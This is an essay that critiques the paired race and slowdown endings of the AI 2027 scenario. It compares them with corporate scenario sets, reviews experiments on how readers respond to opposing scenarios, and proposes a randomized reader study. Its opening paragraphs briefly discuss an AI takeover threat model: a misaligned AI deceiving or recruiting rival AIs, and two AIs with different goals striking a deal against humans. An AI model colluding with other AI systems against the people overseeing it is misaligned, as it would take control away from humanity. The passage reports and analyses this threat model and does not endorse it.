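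Sergey does some of this in the second half of *LessDoom*. He points out that the takeover depends on all the newest AIs being identical, sharing a memory that people can't read and working on a single problem, and on nobody else having an AI as good. He expects companies to build many different AIs, some of them trained to catch others lying. When he wrote, four American companies had models at roughly the same level, and he allowed for one strong Chinese competitor. A misaligned AI would have to deceive the other four or win them over, and he thinks it could win them over only if they were misaligned in the same way.

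If each of the five AIs independently had a 50% chance of being misaligned, all five would be misaligned only about 3% of the time. But the companies train their models by similar methods, so a flaw in one is likely to appear in the others, and the real figure could be far higher. AIs with different goals might also cooperate. In the race ending, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have somewhat different goals but still make a deal against the humans. Sergey's argument gives some reason to think that people could survive a race, but not enough to consider racing safe.

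Harms thinks the race ending is the only realistic one, but he also calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". The team wrote its story one plausible step at a time. People who plan building projects that way usually finish late, because each step looks likely but something unlikely happens anyway. Harms's examples of such surprises are tariffs, terrorist attacks and secrets that could get a chief executive arrested, and he thinks surprises can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. Someone could agree that the race ending is the most likely single story and still give people a fair chance of surviving, because something may interrupt the race.

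In Eli Lifland's rough estimates for *AI 2040*, the plans that lead back to the two endings differ by only 15 percentage points in their chance of avoiding an AI takeover. The endings themselves suggest a much larger difference, between almost certain death and survival. A 15-point gain is an excellent reason to slow down, but a government that had to risk a war for it would want to know that the gain was 15 points and not 100.

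### Five checks

A reader of a new scenario set could first check whether it gives probabilities. Two endings of similar length look about equally likely, and without numbers the reader can't correct that impression. The reader could then check whether the branches assume equal luck, since otherwise the policy gets credit for events it didn't cause, as in the lucky slowdown example.

She should also check whether the better branch shows the policy's drawbacks, because if it leaves them out, the policy will seem worth adopting however serious they are. Including a case in which the favored choice fails or the rejected one succeeds, like the empty boxes in the climate grid, helps a great deal because it shows what else the outcome depends on. Finally, she should find out what the writers want. Their preference doesn't make them wrong, but it suggests where to look for mistakes.

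| | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Shell, 1992 | Shell, 2008 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the writers give probabilities? | No, but they call the standard world the least improbable | No | No | For dates, but not for the endings |
| Do the branches have equal luck? | Economic growth is similar, other luck varies | No, luck is what divides the worlds | Partly: energy pressures are the same, but cooperation works out only in Blueprints | No, the slowdown gets most of the good luck |
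| Do they show what the better branch costs? | Hardly, because growth is so similar | Some: more competition for oil companies | Some: emitters pay for carbon | Some: a lost lead, concentrated power and a risk of war |
| Does the favored choice ever fail, or the other succeed? | They favor no choice | They favor no choice | No | No |
| Do they state a preference? | No, though the names suggest one | No | Yes, the chief executive did | Yes, about the vote |

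The two older sets do badly on several checks, but this does little harm to the people who commissioned them. A Shell manager testing a gas project against New Frontiers and Barricades did not need a version in which both scenarios had equal luck, because he was preparing for luck to vary. Probabilities would have helped him more, since he had to decide how much to invest.

A trade minister, unlike Shell, partly decides whether to open her country's borders, so for her New Frontiers and Barricades depend on policy. If she treats the pair as advice, she sees one world that opens up and gets richer and another that closes and struggles, but she can't tell how much of the difference trade policy caused. The pair also comes without a stated preference, which would have put her on her guard. Shell has released public versions of its scenarios since that same year, so ministers could read them,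 and a set that is fair to the client who ordered it can mislead other readers.

The columns for Shell in 2008 and *AI 2027* are very similar. In each, people who act early do well and people who delay do badly, and somebody responsible for the set has said which outcome he prefers. Neither set contains a world in which early action fails, so critics could make nearly the same objection to both. The AI Futures Project has been more open than Shell about how it worked, so readers of the notes on its website can discount the slowdown ending accordingly.

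The weakest parts would be easy to repair. One sentence giving the writers' odds for each ending would supply the missing probabilities. Showing a slowdown that fails would require a third ending, and Sergey has already suggested one, in which the United States slows down alone and China wins. It would fit naturally in December 2027, when the two countries' AIs are about equally capable. The writers would then have to decide whether China's AI obeys China. If it doesn't, people die much as they do in the race ending, and the slowdown gains them a few months. If it does, readers would have to compare a world controlled by the Chinese government with one controlled by the Oversight Committee, which they don't have to do with either published ending.

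## How paired scenarios affect the people who read them

Sergey expected most readers to take *AI 2027*'s two endings as advice, but checking this requires evidence about readers. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists and management researchers have run experiments on people who read scenarios, mostly with students and on topics such as phone sales and freight. None of the experiments described here used a story about AI, but several tested situations similar to reading two opposite endings.

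### Several scenarios and confidence

People tend to be too sure of their forecasts. The ranges they are 95% certain will contain next month's sales, for example, are usually too narrow. Planners have long hoped that reading about several futures would correct this overconfidence.

In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast quantities that mattered to a strategic issue of their choosing, such as a profit margin or market share, and to give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker's explanation was that scenarios use one mistake, the conjunction fallacy, to counteract people's tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. People often find a detailed story more likely than a bare claim, although adding details can't make the claim more likely. A councillor might think "the embankment gives way after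 a week of rain and the town floods" more likely than "the town floods", even though the first is only one way the second could happen. But if the story gets her to take floods seriously, she may give a more sensible range.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) got the opposite result. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like the world's population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than students who had used none. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, offer two possible reasons for the conflict: Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects, and he had no control group, so he couldn't rule out that people simply widen their ranges when asked a second time.

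Phadnis and colleagues then tested scenarios on people who make such judgments for a living. They ran day-long workshops at American transportation agencies, which had invited shipping executives, government planners and other experts to advise on the next 30 years of freight infrastructure. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each proposed investment and how sure they were. At the workshop, they spent the morning in groups, each working on a single scenario, and then answered the same questions again. After lunch they saw all three or four scenarios, heard how the other groups had voted, and answered a third time.

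Many experts changed their minds, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At a state transportation department, 55% of 343 judgments changed between the first questionnaire and the last, yet the experts called 46% of their judgments "highly certain" both times. At an ocean port, 69% of 285 judgments changed, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. Some of these changes may be noise, because people often give different answers when asked the same question twice on a seven-point scale. The workshops also had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice.

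The morning session is a better guide to how reading only one ending of a story affects someone. At the port, when experts changed their minds about a project that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favored the project, compared with 47% of changes overall. When the group had found a project wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it, compared with 53% overall. So people who had studied one future seemed to judge investments partly by how they would do in that future. But the same experts had voted on which projects were useful, so a persuasive colleague could have swayed both the vote and the questionnaires.

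Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed about 36% of their judgments after the morning session, while the other experts at the state department changed nearly 70%. Part of the difference is an artifact, since someone already at the top of the scale can't become more certain. But readers with settled views about AI may well be less likely to change their judgments too.

### A pair of opposites

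Wack advised against a middle scenario and expected managers given only an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario to settle halfway between them. Readers may instead pay attention to one scenario and ignore the other.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey charts of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over 20 weeks. The students had to forecast demand for the next week and decide how many units to make. Some saw only the charts, while the rest also read two paragraphs about each product. For one phone, the first paragraph described good reviews and a well-judged price, and the second described a dispute with a supplier that could stop production. Demand for every product varied at random around 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast.

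| What the students saw | Students | Average distance from the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 23 | 16.9 units |
| Charts and a mildly worded pair | 23 | 24.3 units |
| Charts and a strongly worded pair | 22 | 23.4 units |

A commercial forecasting program that had only the charts was off by 10.7 units on average.

Students in every group read too much into the latest week's demand, but those with scenarios did so more. If that demand were 20 units above average, a student with only the charts would typically forecast about 21 units too many, and one who had also read the scenarios about 30 too many. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that students noticed the paragraph that agreed with the latest week and discounted the other one, but they inferred this from the forecasts and did not measure what students paid attention to.

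The scenarios didn't eliminate overconfidence. In 402 of 408 forecasts, students across the three groups underestimated how much demand varied. Yet those who had read the scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting, so readers' ratings are evidently a poor measure of whether a scenario helped.

The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of scenarios. A formula produced the demand figures, so nothing in the paragraphs could affect them, and students did best by ignoring what they had read. A real dispute with a supplier could well reduce sales, and a forecaster who ignored it would do worse. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a balanced pair of scenarios must have a balanced effect. Someone who reads *AI 2027* the week after an AI agent breaks into a company may think the news confirms the race ending and skim the other one. Readers could also favor the more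 optimistic ending. Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) found that people predicting when they would finish a task focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones.

A second paper, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019), includes the two experiments that come closest to a story with two endings. Participants forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that either a best case or a worst case would happen. Some had read only that scenario, while others had also read its opposite. Those who had read both made more extreme forecasts, higher for the best case and lower for the worst, and were more confident in them. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, because participants were forecasting only what would happen if the first one came true.

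Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who read only the race ending put the chance of disaster after a race at 60%, and people who read only the slowdown ending put it at 40% after a slowdown. If reading both moved these estimates to 70% and 30%, the vote between racing and slowing down would seem to change the risk by 40 points instead of 20. Some of that increase might be reasonable because *AI 2027*'s endings, unlike two separate business scenarios, share a past, so readers can learn something about one ending from what OpenBrain's researchers discover about Agent-4 in the other.

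### Choosing what to do

Readers can come to see a future as worse or more likely without changing their minds about what a government should do. Phadnis and colleagues studied policy choices in their last workshop, at a federal transportation agency, where 27 experts each recommended how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, including ports and border crossings. The experts chose from four strategies, which ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside for later.

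Specific projects made up 65% of the experts' recommendations before the workshop and 50% after they had seen several scenarios. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. The shift looks real, but the statistical test treated the 351 recommendations as independent, even though each expert made 13 of them. The questionnaire also stated how flexible each strategy was, which may have suggested what a thoughtful planner would prefer.

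*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) included a comparison group, which the workshops lacked. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainties either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options similarly, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the range of possible conditions. In another laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business game had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Analyzing multiple scenarios helped them switch, apparently by building their belief in a new strategy, though how much it helped depended on how well they had been doing.

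Even if scenarios made the fishery managers and transportation experts more cautious, *AI 2027* may not win support for a slowdown. The managers and experts faced uncertain conditions and looked for a strategy that would cope with them. In *AI 2027*, the two endings follow from different decisions, and it isn't obvious which decision keeps more options open. Someone who favors slowing down will say that OpenBrain can always speed up again, while someone who favors racing will say that a lost lead over China may be permanent.

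Other differences make it hard to guess even how large the effect would be. Goodwin's students read a paragraph or two per product, whereas *AI 2027* follows its characters for years, and a longer story could be much more persuasive. Phadnis and colleagues suspect that scenarios have to be very elaborate to influence experienced executives. On the other hand, the agencies picked their experts and kept them in a room for a day, while readers of *AI 2027* choose to read it, may stop after one ending, and have probably already heard somebody's opinion of it. Unlike a company forecasting phone sales, they also can't find out the next week whether they were right.

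### Vance and other readers

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is probably J. D. Vance, the US Vice President. Vance appeared on the columnist Ross Douthat's podcast after Kokotajlo had been a guest, and told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance replied. He wondered whether China would pause too, or whether Americans would end up enslaved to an AI under Chinese control.

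One critic took this as proof that *AI 2027* had failed. In his view, most people read it as a warning about competition with China, and the race between OpenBrain and DeepCent distracts them from the safety problem. But nobody recorded what Vance thought before he read the scenario, so his answer is consistent with almost any effect it could have had on him. He may have worried about China long before, or the scenario may have made him worry more. Or he might once have ruled out a pause altogether, in which case "I don't know" would be progress.

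The outcome Vance feared is also the one that Sergey complained was missing from both endings. Vance might have been supplying the missing outcome himself, or he might just have been repeating a common argument in Washington. He is also an unusual reader because the Vice President wins the next presidential election in the slowdown ending.

Some readers treated the slowdown as a goal. In an online discussion of the scenario, one asked what an ordinary person should do if its premises were right, and suggested publicizing *AI 2027* to put more pressure on powerful politicians to take the slowdown path. The reader also suggested buying Nvidia shares and moving to the United States, because Americans would get most of the benefits of a slowdown. Only the first suggestion is an attempt to influence the committee's vote; the others are ways to prepare for a future that somebody else decides, much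 as Shell prepared for New Frontiers and Barricades.

Anecdotes like these show that such reactions exist, but not how common they are or whether the scenario caused them. Suppose that 40% of *AI 2027*'s readers already wanted to slow AI down and that reading it changed nobody's mind. Comment sections could still fill with calls for a slowdown, because people who already cared about the issue would be the most likely to finish it and write about it, while readers who were bored or reassured would mostly leave without commenting.

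### An experiment with the endings

Somebody could measure the effect directly by giving different readers different endings. Everyone would read the shared story up to the committee's vote, and chance would determine what came next:

| What readers get after the shared story | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How much answers change without any ending |
| The race ending | Whether a disaster is enough to raise support for slowing down |
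| The slowdown ending | Whether a hopeful ending is enough |
| The race, then the slowdown | Whether the pair does more than either ending alone |
| The slowdown, then the race | Whether the order matters |
| The race, then a slowdown that fails | Whether support depends on the slowdown going well |

Before and after reading, each reader would estimate the chance that people lose control of AI if the leading company races, and the chance if it slows down. The gap between the two estimates shows how much the reader thinks the decision matters. If Goodwin's contrast effect applies to *AI 2027*, the gap should be wider among people who read both endings than the gap implied by the separate estimates of people who read only one. Readers would also say whether they support specific policies, such as a pause by one company or a treaty with China, since someone can fear a race and still oppose every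 available way of stopping it.

The version with the failed slowdown would be the most informative of the six. If its readers support slowing down almost as much as people who read the successful one, most of the persuasive effect comes from the race ending. If support collapses, the support among readers of the published pair depends on the slowdown's good luck. Two kinds of failure would be worth trying, one in which China wins, as Sergey suggested, and one in which OpenBrain's researchers run out of time. The Chinese victory would test Vance's worry and might reduce support far more.

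Suppose half the readers in one group support a pause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in another group, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the experiment would need about 1,560 readers per group, or roughly 9,400 in all. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 2,300 in all. Adjusting for the answers each reader gave before reading could reduce these numbers considerably.

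Many people would give up partway through a story this long. If the race ending upset people and the most anxious quit, those who finished would look calmer than the whole group was. The researchers should therefore try to get final answers from everyone who started. They should also ask again some months later, because a change of mind that fades within a week won't have much influence on policy.

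Even a large effect would not prove that the endings had misled anyone, since some readers may have learned about a danger they had never considered. The results would also apply better to the public than to the few officials who might one day sit on a committee like OpenBrain's. Researchers could run a smaller study with congressional staff, but they would struggle to find enough who didn't already know the endings.
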